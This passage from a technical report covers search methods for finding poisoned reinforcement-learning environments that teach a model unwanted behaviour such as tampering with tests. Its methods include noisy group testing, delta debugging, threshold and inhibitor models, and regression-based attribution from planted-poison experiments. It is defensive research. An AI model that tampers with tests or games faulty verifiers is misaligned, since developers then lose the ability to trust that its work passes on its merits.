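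Halving would have discarded environment 11 after the second run. Here its probability falls to 3.4%, and each later correct verdict on an evenly split pool multiplies it by 1.68. Six such verdicts would raise it to about 75%.

Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, cite a result by Burnashev and Zigangirov from 1974 on how long such a search takes. To find one target among N with a failure chance of δ, the average number of runs need not exceed

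[log₂ N + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − q)/q)] / (1 − h(q)).

For one culprit among 4,000 environments and a 1% failure chance, this is 57 runs, compared with 12 when verdicts are reliable. The alternative, ordinary halving with a majority vote at each step, takes about 15 seeds for each of the 12 steps, or 180 runs, although ending a vote once its result is certain can save some.

Gretta and Price's own algorithm handles a harder problem, in which the error chance differs from one query to the next and some queries give the wrong answer almost half the time. This can happen in retraining, because a pool in which the behavior is only weakly learned would have a rate near the threshold. In their experiments with error chances around 40%, the algorithm beat repetition once there were more than about a thousand candidates. With a billion candidates, repetition needed 2.3 times as many queries. With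 4,000 environments, the gain over repetition in such a noisy search might be modest.

The same method works for other unreliable tests, and Google uses a Bayesian search to find faulty code changes. Retraining adds a difficulty because the searchers may need to enlarge a small pool with environments they have cleared, and noisy tests never clear an environment completely. If 800 of these environments each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the poisoned one, together they have an 8% chance of including it. The searchers therefore have to count them as part of the pool when they update the probabilities.

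### Searching for several culprits

With several culprits, a positive verdict no longer points to a single environment. Teo and Scarlett solve this in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* by searching for the lowest-numbered culprit. Every pool consists of environments 1 to i, so the behavior should appear exactly when the lowest-numbered culprit is at or below i, however many other culprits there are. The search therefore has a single target again. They also add an imaginary culprit at the end of the list. If the search settles on it, the list probably contains no real culprits.

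Their simplest algorithm divides the environments into k blocks and trains on each whole block several times, with a majority vote, to see whether it contains a culprit. Where it does, a noisy binary search finds the first one. The searchers remove it and test the block again. Teo and Scarlett prove that the average number of runs is at most about

k log₂(N/k) / (1 − h(q)),

plus a term proportional to k log(k/δ), where δ sets the allowed failure chance. As N grows, the total approaches the lower bound, provided that the number of culprits grows very slowly and δ does not shrink too fast.

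With three culprits among 4,000 environments, the extra term is large. The main term is 84 runs, but for a total failure chance of 1%, the three binary searches take up to about 61 runs each on average, and the six block tests take about 10 each if voting stops early. The total is roughly 240 runs, which is no better than the one-round design that compares whole sets. An adaptive search that tracked a probability for every possible set of three culprits could do better. If it could always find a pool that split the total probability in half, the formula for a single target suggests it would need about 115 runs.

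In two refinements in the paper, the search for poisoned environments runs at a lower confidence level, and repeated tests then check each candidate. This improves the guarantees when many environments are poisoned, but Teo and Scarlett suspect that it may bring no benefit at practical sizes.

The simulations covered only the simplest version, with 500 items, 10 culprits and an error chance of 0.05. This version used significantly fewer tests on average than one-round designs with the two best-performing decoding methods from an earlier comparison. When it failed, it had often missed just one culprit or wrongly flagged just one item. The number of tests varied between trials, so a fixed budget would reduce the advantage.

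An adaptive search may even do better than it did in the simulation, because the simulation's binary-search step used an algorithm by Karp and Kleinberg that did worse than plain repetition in all of Gretta and Price's experiments, though those used much noisier answers. However, an error chance of 0.05 is far more favorable than the 0.16 in the invented example.

### Errors in one direction

The analysis so far assumes that false alarms and misses are equally likely. Reinforcement learning could easily produce more misses, because a model has to find an exploit before training can reinforce it. In some runs the culprit is present but the model never finds the exploit, so the behavior does not appear. If the behavior almost never appears without a culprit, nearly all the errors are misses.

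Misses alone raise the lower bound less than symmetric errors of the same frequency, because without false alarms a positive verdict proves that the pool contains a culprit. If 16% of the runs with a culprit miss it, the lower bound for the running example is 50 runs, compared with 91 for a symmetric error chance of 0.16. Even if half of the runs with a culprit miss it, the bound is 104, about the same as for a symmetric error chance of 0.18.

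*Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (Scarlett, 2018) compares this case with its opposite, in which a pool without culprits sometimes tests positive but a pool with one never tests negative. One test can supply the same amount of information in both cases, which sets a minimum number of tests. With misses only, a three-round search can approach that minimum as N grows, as long as culprits become an ever smaller share of the environments. With false alarms only, the number of tests must also meet a second minimum that grows like k log k.

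False alarms make the search require more runs than misses alone do. Suppose the searchers have found some culprits and want to know whether environment A is another. A pool that contains another culprit should test positive with or without A, so only pools in which A is the sole possible culprit help. One positive from such a pool is enough if the only errors are misses, but if false alarms occur, each positive could be an accident, and the searchers need enough of them for every culprit. The difference is negligible with three culprits but becomes important when a large share of the environments are poisoned.

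When a run fails to learn from a culprit in its training pool, the resulting error also depends on the form of the test. In a keep-only test, the searchers wrongly conclude that the pool is clean. In a leave-out test, they see the behavior disappear and wrongly conclude that the removed environments include every culprit. A leave-out test therefore needs control runs with nothing removed, to measure how often the behavior fails to appear anyway.

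Raising the threshold from 8% to 12% does not help overall in the invented example. It cuts false alarms to about 2%, but half of the runs with a culprit now fall below the threshold, and the lower bound rises from 91 runs to 131.

### Errors shared by all runs

All of these results assume that errors are independent from run to run, but some will not be. Every run may start from a checkpoint that already shows some of the behavior, as happened on one of Nautiyal's seeds, or the evaluation prompts may elicit it unusually often. Suppose such a cause raises every rate in the invented example by 2 percentage points. With the threshold still at 8%, false alarms rise from 16% to 31% and misses fall to 7%. Adding seeds does not correct this, because they all have the same offset.

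Control runs can correct for this 2-point rise if they share the starting checkpoint, training settings and prompts. Their averages then rise by the same amount, so the searchers can move the threshold to 10%.

An error that depends on the subset is harder to detect. If the other environments in a pool reliably prevent the model from learning from the poisoned one, every seed will produce the same wrong result, and so a majority vote will also be wrong. A different pool may not have this problem, which is another reason to prefer new subsets to new seeds.

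Chan and colleagues distinguish random errors from worst-case errors, in which an adversary may choose which verdicts are wrong, up to a fixed share. Unlike random errors, errors with a shared cause may tend to favor one particular wrong answer. In the one-round design with pools of a quarter of the environments, the true set and a rival that differs in one environment predict different results in only 21% of the runs. If the verdicts are wrong in half of those runs, or 10.5% of all runs, the rival fits the results as well as the true set does, and the design can fail however many runs there are.

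### Stopping and confirming

A developer who tracks the probability of each possible set of culprits can stop searching when one set reaches a chosen probability, say 95%, or when a budget fixed beforehand runs out. The pools can still be chosen in advance. *Privacy-Resolution Tradeoff for Adaptive Noisy Twenty Questions Estimation* (2026) describes a search in which the number of questions depends on earlier answers but the questions themselves do not. A developer could likewise prepare a long list of random pools, train on them in batches, and stop once one set reaches the chosen probability. If the budget runs out first, the probabilities of the remaining candidates can still help the developer decide which environments to inspect.

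The 95% is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. If the searchers assume an error chance of 0.05 when it is really 0.16, they will calculate 99.7% certainty from two agreeing verdicts on a half, when the correct figure is 96.5%. The calculation also assigns all the probability to the sets it includes. If it includes only sets of three and there are four culprits, some set of three may still reach 95%.

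The searchers should therefore confirm the answer with new runs on fresh seeds. The runs that produced the candidates cannot provide a fair check, because among thousands of environments some harmless ones will appear poisoned by chance. After 100 runs, each using a random quarter of the environments, any given environment has been in about 25. For a poisoned environment, an average of 21 of those 25 runs test positive. Among the 3,997 harmless environments, the one with the most positive runs typically has 22.

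Confirmation has to check for two mistakes, one of which is that the search missed a culprit. To check for this, the searchers remove all the candidates and train on the rest. Under the invented numbers, the average of six new seeds falls on the wrong side of the 8% threshold less than 1% of the time. If the searchers doubt the threshold, they can compare the average with that of new control runs, from which they removed the same number of randomly chosen environments. For a similar chance of error, this comparison takes about 11 seeds on each side, or 22 runs.

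Removing all the candidates cannot show whether one of them is harmless, because removing a harmless environment along with the culprits still stops the behavior. To find out, the searchers train on each candidate separately, together with environments that are very unlikely to be culprits. With six seeds for each of three candidates, this adds 18 runs.

Because confirmation catches most mistakes, the search can stop earlier. Gretta and Price describe a result by Gu and Xu for cases where the allowed failure chance is very small. In these cases, running a search with a moderate failure chance, checking the result, and repeating the search if the check fails takes fewer queries than one long search. For a single culprit, accepting a 10% failure chance instead of 1% shortens the search from 57 runs to 48. If the behavior persists after the candidates are removed, at least one culprit is probably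 still in the training set. The searchers then add the confirmation runs to their earlier evidence, allow for more culprits, and continue.

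## Theory of interacting culprits

The run counts so far assume that any one culprit is enough to teach the behavior, whatever else is in the training set, which is not guaranteed in reinforcement learning. One environment might teach a model to edit files outside its task, another might reward it whenever the tests pass, no matter how, and the model might learn to tamper with tests only if it trains on both. Such interactions can mislead a search even when every verdict is correct, so the examples below leave out seed noise until the last two parts.

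### Five patterns

Suppose there are eight environments, and numbers 3 and 6 affect the behavior. As in the earlier invented example, a model trained without either shows the behavior on 4% of prompts, and the threshold is 8%. The searchers use plain halving and always train on the lower-numbered half.

| Pattern | Neither | Only 3 | Only 6 | Both | First environment named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
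| Either suffices | 4% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 3 |
| Both are needed | 4% | 4% | 4% | 12% | 8 (harmless) |
| Minimum total dose | 4% | 12% | 4% | 12% | 3 |
| Effects add up | 4% | 7% | 9% | 12% | 6 |
| 6 masks 3 | 4% | 12% | 4% | 4% | none |

If either environment 3 or environment 6 is enough to cause the problem on its own, halving finds environment 3, and the usual check after removing it leads to a second pass that finds environment 6. Searchers miss environment 6 only if they skip that check.

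If environments 3 and 6 are both needed, the behavior does not appear with environments 1–4, with 5 and 6, or with 7, so the searchers conclude that 8 is the culprit. All three test results are correct, but the searchers wrongly assume that a pool without the behavior contains no culprits. Removing 8 changes nothing, and further passes lead them to blame 7 and then 6. Removing 6 stops the behavior, so they end the search having wrongly blamed 7 and 8 and never suspected 3. The earlier advice to enlarge small pools with cleared environments happens to help. With 1–4 in every later pool, the behavior appears for 1–6 but not for 1–5, so the search correctly identifies 6, though it still misses 3.

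To illustrate the minimum dose, suppose that environment 3 has 60 tasks with a faulty verifier, environment 6 has 40, and the model learns the behavior only if it trains on at least 50 such tasks. Halving finds environment 3, and removing it stops the behavior because the remaining 40 faulty tasks are too few. Environment 6 passes every check, so the behavior returns if the developer later adds an environment with ten more faulty tasks.

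When the culprits' effects add up, the search result depends on the threshold. Environments 1–4 give a rate of 7%, which is below the threshold and so counts as no behavior, and the search moves on to find environment 6. Removing environment 6 lowers the rate to 7%, so the search ends while 3 of the 8 added percentage points remain. The searchers would notice the remaining effect if they compared the 7% with the rate before reinforcement learning instead of with the threshold.

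Masking can hide the problem altogether. Environment 6 might have a strict verifier that gives tampered solutions no reward, so the model unlearns what environment 3 taught it. A control run on all eight environments then shows no tampering, and nobody starts a search until someone drops environment 6 for an unrelated reason. Another culprit that environment 6 does not mask could keep the tampering visible. If the searchers remove that culprit first, the tampering disappears, and environment 3 stays in the training set with only environment 6 suppressing its effect.

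### Which kind of test to use

When any one culprit is enough to cause the behavior, keep-only tests follow the ordinary group-testing rule. When all culprits are needed, leave-out tests follow it instead, because the behavior disappears exactly when the removed environments include at least one culprit.

The earlier noise-free run counts therefore still apply if the searchers choose which environments to remove the same way they previously chose which to keep. In the running example, with all three culprits needed, leaving out a random 825 environments makes the behavior disappear about half the time. Repeated halving again takes at most 36 runs. After finding a culprit, however, the searchers must put it back into every later training set, because the behavior cannot appear without it. The training sets also stay large, with 3,175 environments when the searchers leave out a random 825 and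 at least 2,000 in repeated halving. This makes each run more expensive but leaves the model enough to learn from.

To find out which rule applies, the searchers can train once on a random half of the environments and once on the other half. If there are three culprits, the split separates them three times out of four. When it does, the behavior appears in both runs if any one culprit is enough, and in neither if all three are needed. If the behavior appears in exactly one run, the split is uninformative and the searchers try another. If this happens with every split, there may be a single culprit, or three of which any two are enough.

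### Delta debugging

Programmers met the same difficulty with code changes. In *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, Zeller (1999) looks for the changes in an update that make a program fail. In his main example, the update changed 178,000 lines of the debugger GDB. His method, delta debugging, applies a subset of the changes and runs the program. This is a keep-only test with program failure in place of the behavior.

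Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describes a version called ddmin, which shrinks a failing set step by step. Applied to environments, it starts with the full set in two parts and follows three rules:

1. If one part alone produces the behavior, continue with that part, split in two.
2. If no part does, leave out each part in turn. If the behavior survives, drop that part for good.
3. If neither rule applies, split the parts into smaller ones and try again.

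The procedure stops when every part is a single environment and none can be dropped. If environments 3 and 6 are both needed, it takes these runs:

| Run | Environments kept | Behavior | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | does not appear | |
| 2 | 5–8 | does not appear | Neither half is enough, so split into pairs |
| 3 | 3–8 | appears | Drop 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | does not appear | Keep 5 and 6 for now |
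| 5 | 3–6 | appears | Drop 7 and 8, then split into single environments |
| 6 | 4–6 | does not appear | Keep 3 |
| 7 | 3, 5, 6 | appears | Drop 4 |
| 8 | 3, 6 | appears | Drop 5 |

Plain halving fails after run 1 because it works only if the other half contains the whole cause. ddmin also tests 5–8, which shows that the cause is split between the halves. It then removes small parts while leaving most of the set in place.

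The table omits runs on subsets of pools that had already failed to produce the behavior. Training on 3 and 4 alone, for example, seems pointless after run 1. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, allow this shortcut when the problem has what they call monotony, meaning that if a set does not produce the failure, none of its subsets does. Without the shortcut, the example takes 16 runs. Masking breaks monotony, because removing the masking environment can make the behavior appear. Seed noise also makes the shortcut risky, because missing the behavior in one run would rule out every subset of the pool used in that run.

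The earlier algorithm in Zeller's 1999 paper solves the same example in seven tests. When neither half fails alone, it searches each half while keeping all of the other half in place. It finds 3 by dividing 1–4 with 5–8 present, then finds 6 by dividing 5–8 with 1–4 present. This suits retraining better. With 4,000 environments and one of the two culprits in each half, every pool would have at least 2,000 environments, whereas ddmin ends by training on the two culprits alone, which may teach the model too little to produce a detectable effect.

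### What a minimal set leaves out

ddmin returns a 1-minimal set, meaning that the set produces the behavior and removing any single environment from it makes the behavior disappear. The set may not be the smallest possible, because removing two environments together might leave the behavior in place even when removing either one does not. This can happen if each of the two masks the effect of a third environment when the other is absent, but they cancel out when both are present. To rule out every such case, the searchers would have to test all subsets, and a set of 20 environments has more than a million.

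A problem can also have several minimal sets. Suppose environment 2 causes the problem by itself, and environments 5 and 7 cause it together. ddmin returns environment 2 if it tests 1–4 first, but returns 5 and 7 if it tests 5–8 first. *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* (Lee, Riener and De Micheli, 2022) reports the same dependence on order for circuits that crash design software, where a different order of reductions can lead to a smaller result.

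Redundant culprits are the main danger. If either environment 3 or environment 6 alone is enough to cause the failure, ddmin narrows the eight environments to environment 3 and stops. That result is 1-minimal but omits environment 6. Zeller's remedy is to remove the set ddmin found and run ddmin again on the rest.

He did this with a C program that crashed the GNU compiler. Switching on all 31 of the compiler's optimization options prevented the crash, so he searched for the options responsible. Seven tests found one. He removed it from the list, and seven more tests found another. The crash came back with the remaining 29 options switched on, which showed that he had found all the options responsible. The equivalent check on environments is a training run without any of the sets found so far.

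Removing whole sets may discard more environments than necessary. If environments 3 and 6 together produce the behavior, and so do 3 and 7, removing 3 alone stops both combinations, while removing 6 alone leaves 3 and 7 in place. A developer who wants to keep as many environments as possible should therefore find more than one set before removing anything, then look for environments the sets share.

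### The quadratic worst case

Zeller proves that ddmin may need N² + 3N tests for a set of N items. In the worst case, no test gives a usable result until every part is a single item. By then ddmin has tested 2 parts and their complements, then 4, then 8, and so on, for a total of 4N tests. After that, each round removes one item and succeeds only on its last attempt, so the remaining rounds take 2(N − 1) + 2(N − 2) + … + 2 = N² − N tests. For 4,000 environments, the total is about 16 million runs.

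Such a bad case is unlikely with a few culprits. When a single item causes the failure regardless of the others, the search needs at most 2 log₂ N tests, or 24 for 4,000 environments. Cleve and Zeller state that if monotony holds and every test gives a clear result, the worst-case number of tests grows only in proportion to N.

A minimum dose can still make the search slow. The program FLEX crashed on any sequence of at least 2,121 characters of certain kinds. ddmin reduced a million-character input to 2,122 characters in 494 tests, then needed more than 10,000 tests to remove one more. The particular characters that remained meant little, because many other sets of 2,121 would also have caused the crash. If a behavior needs any 50 of several hundred slightly faulty environments, ddmin will return 50 of them and give no reason to suspect the rest.

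Delta debugging allows a third verdict, "unresolved," when a subset of changes does not produce a working program. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is a run that collapses or learns too little to judge. Unresolved tests were the main obstacle in the GDB search, which took 470 tests to find the one responsible change among 8,721. Grouping the changes by file and directory cut this to 289 tests, and grouping by function cut it to 97. Grouping environments by builder or shared verifier code might help in the same way, though these figures come from a single software case.

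### When several culprits must be present

In threshold group testing, a pool tests positive only if it contains at least u culprits. Ordinary group testing is the case u = 1. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing* (van der Hofstad, Müller and Riddlesden, 2026) points out that if u − 1 culprits are already known, adding them to every pool reduces the problem to ordinary group testing, because one more culprit is then enough to turn a pool positive.

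Suppose that the three culprits in the running example are again environments 700, 2,100 and 3,600, and that any two of them are enough to produce the behavior. The searchers train on environments 1 to i, using binary search to choose i. After 12 runs, they find that the behavior first appears when i is 2,100, where the pool gains its second culprit. They then add environment 2,100 to every later pool, so that either of the other two culprits is enough to produce the behavior. Repeated halving finds both in at most 24 more runs. The total is at most 36, the same as when any one culprit is enough.

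Even without this procedure, the number of extra tests is modest if u is small. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Threshold Group Testing* (2013) credits Damaschke with the first adaptive method, which needs on the order of (k + u²) log N tests. According to van der Hofstad and colleagues, the one-round design they study needs about as many tests as ordinary group testing when culprits are rare and N is large, but the pools have to be larger. The best pool contains an average of 0.69 culprits for u = 1, 1.68 for u = 2 and 2.67 for u = 3. Their proof is complete for u = 2 but depends on an unproven assumption for larger values. A one-round design that always works needs many more tests. *Efficient designs for threshold group testing without gap*, by Bui, Chee and Vu (2024), gives one for u = 2 that uses on the order of k³ log N log(N/k) tests.

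The boundary need not be sharp. For example, one culprit might never produce the behavior, two might produce it on only some seeds, and three might always produce it. *Generalized Group Testing* (2021) includes models in which the result in this middle range is arbitrary, is a coin flip, or becomes more likely to be positive with each additional culprit. The last seems closest to training, where a model that gets more practice with a flaw has more chances to find it.

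With additive effects, the searchers can choose u. If each culprit adds 3 points to a base rate of 4%, a threshold of 5.5% detects one culprit and a threshold of 8.5% detects two. *Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds* (2026) studies such tests and finds that they help adaptive searches little, because adaptive searches with ordinary tests already come close to the counting bound.

A dose is also harder to control in training than in a blood test. If every run has the same total number of rollouts, a model trained on half the environments gets twice as many rollouts in each. One culprit in a pool of 2,000 then gives the same dose as two in the full set of 4,000. The behavior can appear in a small pool and vanish when the searchers add harmless environments, which violates monotonicity. They can avoid this by fixing the number of rollouts per environment, so smaller pools get shorter runs.

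### When one environment suppresses another

Group testing with inhibitors is a model for masking that comes from blood testing and drug discovery, where some compounds block the detection of others. In this model, a pool tests positive only if it contains at least one culprit and no inhibitor. *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors* (Ganesan, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2014) gives a method for identifying both culprits and inhibitors from one round of random pools, by counting how often each item appears in positive pools.

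Suppose the running example has three culprits, any of which is enough, and one inhibitor, and each pool is a random quarter of the environments. Pools that include a given culprit test positive 75% of the time, whenever the inhibitor is absent. Pools that include a given harmless environment test positive about 43% of the time, and pools that include the inhibitor never do. After enough runs, these three rates are easy to tell apart. COMP clears any environment seen in a negative pool, so it would almost always clear the culprits. In its 116-run design, each culprit is in about 29 pools, and the chance that none of them includes the inhibitor is about 1 in 4,000.

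If there are k culprits and the inhibitors do not greatly outnumber them, Ganesan and colleagues need on the order of k log N tests, the same order as without inhibitors. If the number of inhibitors, r, is much larger than k, finding both the culprits and the inhibitors takes on the order of (r²/k) log N tests, while finding only the culprits takes about r log N. These results allow a small chance of error. For the one-round designs they compare that guarantee a correct answer, the number of tests grows with the square of r + k or faster.

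In this model one inhibitor blocks every culprit, so a full training set that contains an inhibitor would never show the behavior. *Learning Immune-Defectives Graph through Group Tests* (2015) describes a more realistic situation, in which each inhibitor blocks only some of the culprits and the searchers must also work out which inhibitor blocks which culprit. The paper leaves two cases to future work, inhibitors that weaken a culprit's effect without removing it and harmless items that cancel an inhibitor. Both seem likely in reinforcement learning. For example, a strict verifier would probably lower the behavior rate without bringing it to zero.

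### Measuring an interaction between two suspects

With 4,000 environments there are about 8 million pairs, far too many to test for interactions. Once a search has named two suspects, A and B, the searchers can measure the interaction directly. They train on a fixed set of other environments with neither suspect, with A, with B and with both, using r seeds for each of these four cells. If y₀, y_A, y_B and y_AB are the average behavior rates, the interaction is

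y_AB − y_A − y_B + y₀.

The contrast is zero if B has the same effect with and without A. In the table of five patterns, with 3 as A and 6 as B, it is +8 points when both are needed and −8 when either suffices. But masking also gives −8, and the dose and additive examples both give zero, so the searchers have to look at all four averages, not only the contrast.

Each average has variance σ²/r, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The contrast combines four independent averages, so its variance is 4σ²/r and its standard error is

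2σ/√r.

With σ = 4 points, a standard error of 2 points requires r = 16, or 64 runs in total. This is enough to detect an interaction of 8 points clearly, but one of 4 points would be only two standard errors from zero. Halving the standard error to 1 point takes 256 runs. Measuring the effect of A alone, y_A − y₀, with a standard error of 2 points takes only 16 runs, with eight seeds in each of two cells.

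Testing a third suspect need not require more runs. The searchers can spread the same 64 runs over the eight possible combinations of A, B and C, with eight seeds each. Averaging over the presence and absence of C gives the interaction of A and B with a standard error of 2 points, as before, and the same runs also give the interactions of the other two pairs. The estimate of the three-way interaction is less precise, with a standard error of 4 points if it is defined as the difference between the A-B interaction with C and without C.

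Seven suspects have 128 combinations, but a covering array can test all the small ones in few runs. In *BayesFLo*, Ji, Mak and colleagues (2024) used one to test a machine-learning program with seven settings, each with two options. Twelve runs covered every combination of any three settings, and four of the runs failed. The usual analysis discards each combination that occurs in a successful run and ranks the rest by number of failures, but it left 15 combinations tied with two failures each. Ji and colleagues instead calculate the probability that each combination is a cause, assuming that small combinations are more likely causes than large ones and that the parts of a harmful combination tend to be suspicious themselves. The method would need repeated runs to work on training, because if each verdict had a 0.16 chance of being wrong, about two of the twelve would be.

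Whether two suspects interact can also depend on the scale. Suppose the rate is 4% with neither suspect, 12% with either one alone, and 28% with both. If their effects add, the expected rate with both is 20%, so the suspects appear to reinforce each other. If each suspect triples the rate, the expected rate is 36%, so they appear to interfere with each other. The searchers should choose the scale before looking at the results. The four rates themselves are usually more useful than either interpretation for deciding which environments to remove.

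### Harm spread over many environments

All of these methods search for a short list of culprits. Suppose instead that 400 of the 4,000 environments each raise the behavior rate by 0.02 points, for a total increase from 4% to 12%. A random half contains about 200 of them and gives a rate of about 8%. Variation in that number changes the rate by only about 0.2 points, compared with seed noise of 4 points. With the threshold at 8%, the seed therefore determines whether a half tests positive. Halving would still name one environment after 12 runs, with about a 10% chance that it is one of the 400.

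Testing each environment separately does not help either, because measuring an effect of 0.02 points with a standard error of 0.01 would take 320,000 runs with the environment and 320,000 without it. The theoretical results for large numbers of culprits are also discouraging. Van der Hofstad and colleagues prove that when culprits are a fixed share of all items and a pool tests positive only if it contains at least two, one-round designs with small pools can fail even with a number of tests proportional to N log N.

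*Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori et al., 2016) looks for mislabeled examples in training data. Correcting one label often makes no difference because several errors contribute to the same failure. The paper compares this to an election won by 56 votes to 45, where at least six voters in the majority would have had to switch sides to change the result. It therefore scores each example by how often changing its label changes the outcome across many alternative labelings of the other examples. The equivalent for environments is to estimate each one's average effect over many random subsets, as sparse regression does. Chakarov and colleagues could compute their scores because they approximated the retraining of simple classifiers, but no such shortcut is yet reliable for reinforcement learning.

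The searchers can check for thinly spread harm before starting a long search. They split the environments randomly in half and train on each half with six seeds. One culprit gives averages near 12% and 4%. Several culprits usually give 12% on both sides if any one is enough to cause the harm, and 4% on both sides if all are needed. Averages near 8% on both sides suggest effects that add up. Two equal culprits, one in each half, would give the same averages, but training on quarters distinguishes the two cases. With two culprits, some quarters stay at 8% and others fall to 4%, while thinly spread harm gives about 6% in every quarter.

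If the harm is spread thinly, the searchers can look for a shared flaw instead of individual environments. The 400 environments may all use the same faulty verifier template. Leaving out every environment built on that template would then lower the rate by 8 points, and the developer could repair the template instead of discarding 400 environments. Testing 40 templates instead of individual environments again leaves only a few culprits to find. This works only if the environments that share the flaw are grouped together. If the 400 are spread evenly over 40 groups, removing any one group lowers the rate by 0.2 points, which seed noise would hide.

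## Controlled experiments with planted poison

The run counts so far come from formulas and invented behavior rates. Researchers who plant the poison know which items are poisoned, so they can measure how well a search finds them. Several groups have done this with classifiers, models that sort images or texts into fixed categories. In these experiments, the unwanted behavior is a particular wrong label or a general loss of accuracy, and the search examines images, reviews or whoever supplied them. The researchers measure a search by its precision, the share of flagged items that are poisoned, and its recall, the share of poisoned items that it flags.

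### Removing one source at a time

An older defense, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), retrains the model at least once for every training example and discards the harmful examples. In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, reduced the number of runs by grouping examples by origin. They designed the method for a network of sensors, a few of which an attacker controls. They train one classifier on all the data and another without the data from one sensor, then compare the two on a small set of trusted examples. If accuracy is higher without the sensor's data, they discard that data before testing the next sensor. The number of runs therefore depends on the number of sensors, not the number of examples.

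In one experiment, 2 of 12 simulated devices supplied 200 poisoned examples out of 1,000, which cut accuracy by about 20%. The search brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on clean data when 280 trusted examples were available, but did not improve accuracy with fewer than 120.

The search could also lower accuracy. In a test with 50 examples per device and one device in ten under the attacker's control, accuracy fell from 85.8% without a defense to 83.4% with it, presumably because the search discarded honest devices. With two in ten, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 72.8%, but removing only the attacker's devices, and all of them, would have given 93.0%. All these results come from small support vector machines, which are simple classifiers that take little compute to train.

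The method tests the effect of leaving out one group at a time, which can succeed here because each compromised device separately lowers accuracy.

Baracaldo and colleagues also considered the case without trusted examples, where each source also supplies part of the evaluation data. In a small simulation, one source had added 30 wrong examples to 200 good ones. Removing that source only from the training data lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because its examples in the evaluation set now counted against the corrected model. When they removed the source from the evaluation set too, accuracy rose to 93%.

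The same problem exists in reinforcement learning. If an environment's faulty verifier rewards tampering, a model trained without that environment will score lower on it. The searchers therefore need prompts and scoring that are independent of the suspected environments to measure how often a model tampers.

### Random subsets and regression

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, removed random subsets of the training data instead of single examples, because removing one example may not change what the model does. In one experiment, they added a small red square to 50 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave those images a false label. The trained model then gave that label to new pictures with the square. When they trained on random subsets of many sizes,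 dropping up to half of the images left the model's confidence in the false label unchanged.

The confidence changed only when the subsets contained about 10% to 50% of the images, or 5 to 25 poisoned ones on average. This resembles the minimum-dose pattern, and it means that removing only a few images reveals little. In a version with 20 poisoned images, leaving out a single poisoned image often had as little effect as leaving out a clean one.

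Since the informative subset size is unknown in advance, Lin and colleagues vary it:

1. For each run, they draw a share p from a short list, such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.
2. They include each item with probability p, train a model, and record its confidence in the wrong label.
3. After all the runs, a regression estimates how much each item's presence raises that confidence.

The quantity they estimate is the average marginal effect. If U(S) is the model's confidence after training on a set S, the effect of item n is the average of

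U(S with n added) − U(S)

over random sets S that do not contain n. Applied to environments, U would be the behavior rate. In the running example, suppose again that the rate is 4% without the behavior and 12% with it. If any one culprit is enough, adding a culprit matters only when the other two are absent. If the behavior requires all three, it matters only when the other two are present.

| Share kept | Average effect of a culprit if any one is enough | Average effect if the behavior requires all three |
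|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 40% | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 60% | 1.3 points | 2.9 points |
| 80% | 0.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Average over the list | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |

The searchers don't have to know how the poisoned environments interact before they choose the subsets. An environment that suppresses the behavior would tend to have a negative effect, so the same regression could reveal it. The drawback is that some runs provide little information, however the poisoned environments interact.

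Because p differs between runs, the regression must code each item as 1/(p√v) in runs that include it and −1/((1 − p)√v) in runs that do not, where v is the average of 1/(p(1 − p)) over the list of p values. With this coding, the values for different items are uncorrelated, and the best-fitting coefficient for an item is its average marginal effect divided by √v.

With fewer runs than items, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the results equally well. Lin and colleagues choose among them with LASSO, a regression that penalizes large coefficients. It minimizes

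Σ (y_m − Σ β_n X_mn)² + λ Σ |β_n|,

where y_m is the result of run m, X_mn is the code for item n in that run, and β_n is the item's coefficient. The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, which suits a search where few items matter. A larger λ leaves fewer suspects. To set it, Lin and colleagues repeatedly fit the regression on 95% of the runs and check how well it predicts the rest.

They prove that when only k of the N items have an effect, the overall error in the coefficients shrinks in proportion to √(k log N / M), where M is the number of runs. The required number of runs therefore grows like k log N, much as the counting bound does for small k. The proof does not give a usable value for the constant factor.

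### Limiting false accusations

Among thousands of harmless items, a few will have positive coefficients by chance. To control for this, Lin and colleagues add a fake item, called a knockoff, to the regression for every real one. They assign each knockoff to runs at random, with the same inclusion probability as the real item. The knockoff has no influence on training, so any coefficient it gets is noise. Each real item's score is its own coefficient minus its knockoff's, with negative coefficients set to zero.

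The main results use the strictest setting, in which the search flags only items whose lead over their twin is larger than any twin's lead over a real item. Looser settings allow a chosen proportion of false positives. In a test on CIFAR-10, loosening the rule found slightly more poisoned images but lowered precision considerably.

Knockoffs require a larger regression but no extra training. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, they raised precision from 76.4% to 97.5% while lowering recall from 89.6% to 87.1%. They made little difference where LASSO alone was already precise, as on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

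The regression also makes a large difference. A simpler method compares the average result of the runs that include an item with the average of those that don't. On a collection of Amazon book reviews, this method had a precision of 5.6%, compared with 97.9% for LASSO at the same recall. The simpler method does worse because it treats the effects of all the other poisoned items as noise, while the regression estimates them together.

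### Precision, recall and the number of models

Lin and colleagues report the number of models as

M = c · k · log₂ N,

with a different c for each experiment. An item could be a single image or a source, meaning a group of examples from one user, one website folder or several combined users. In the table, "scratch" means that each model started untrained, and "warm" means that it started from the model already trained on all the data. The model counts come from the formula.

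| Data | Items | Poisoned | Start | c | Models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, subtle image changes | 4,960 | 10 | scratch | 8 | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
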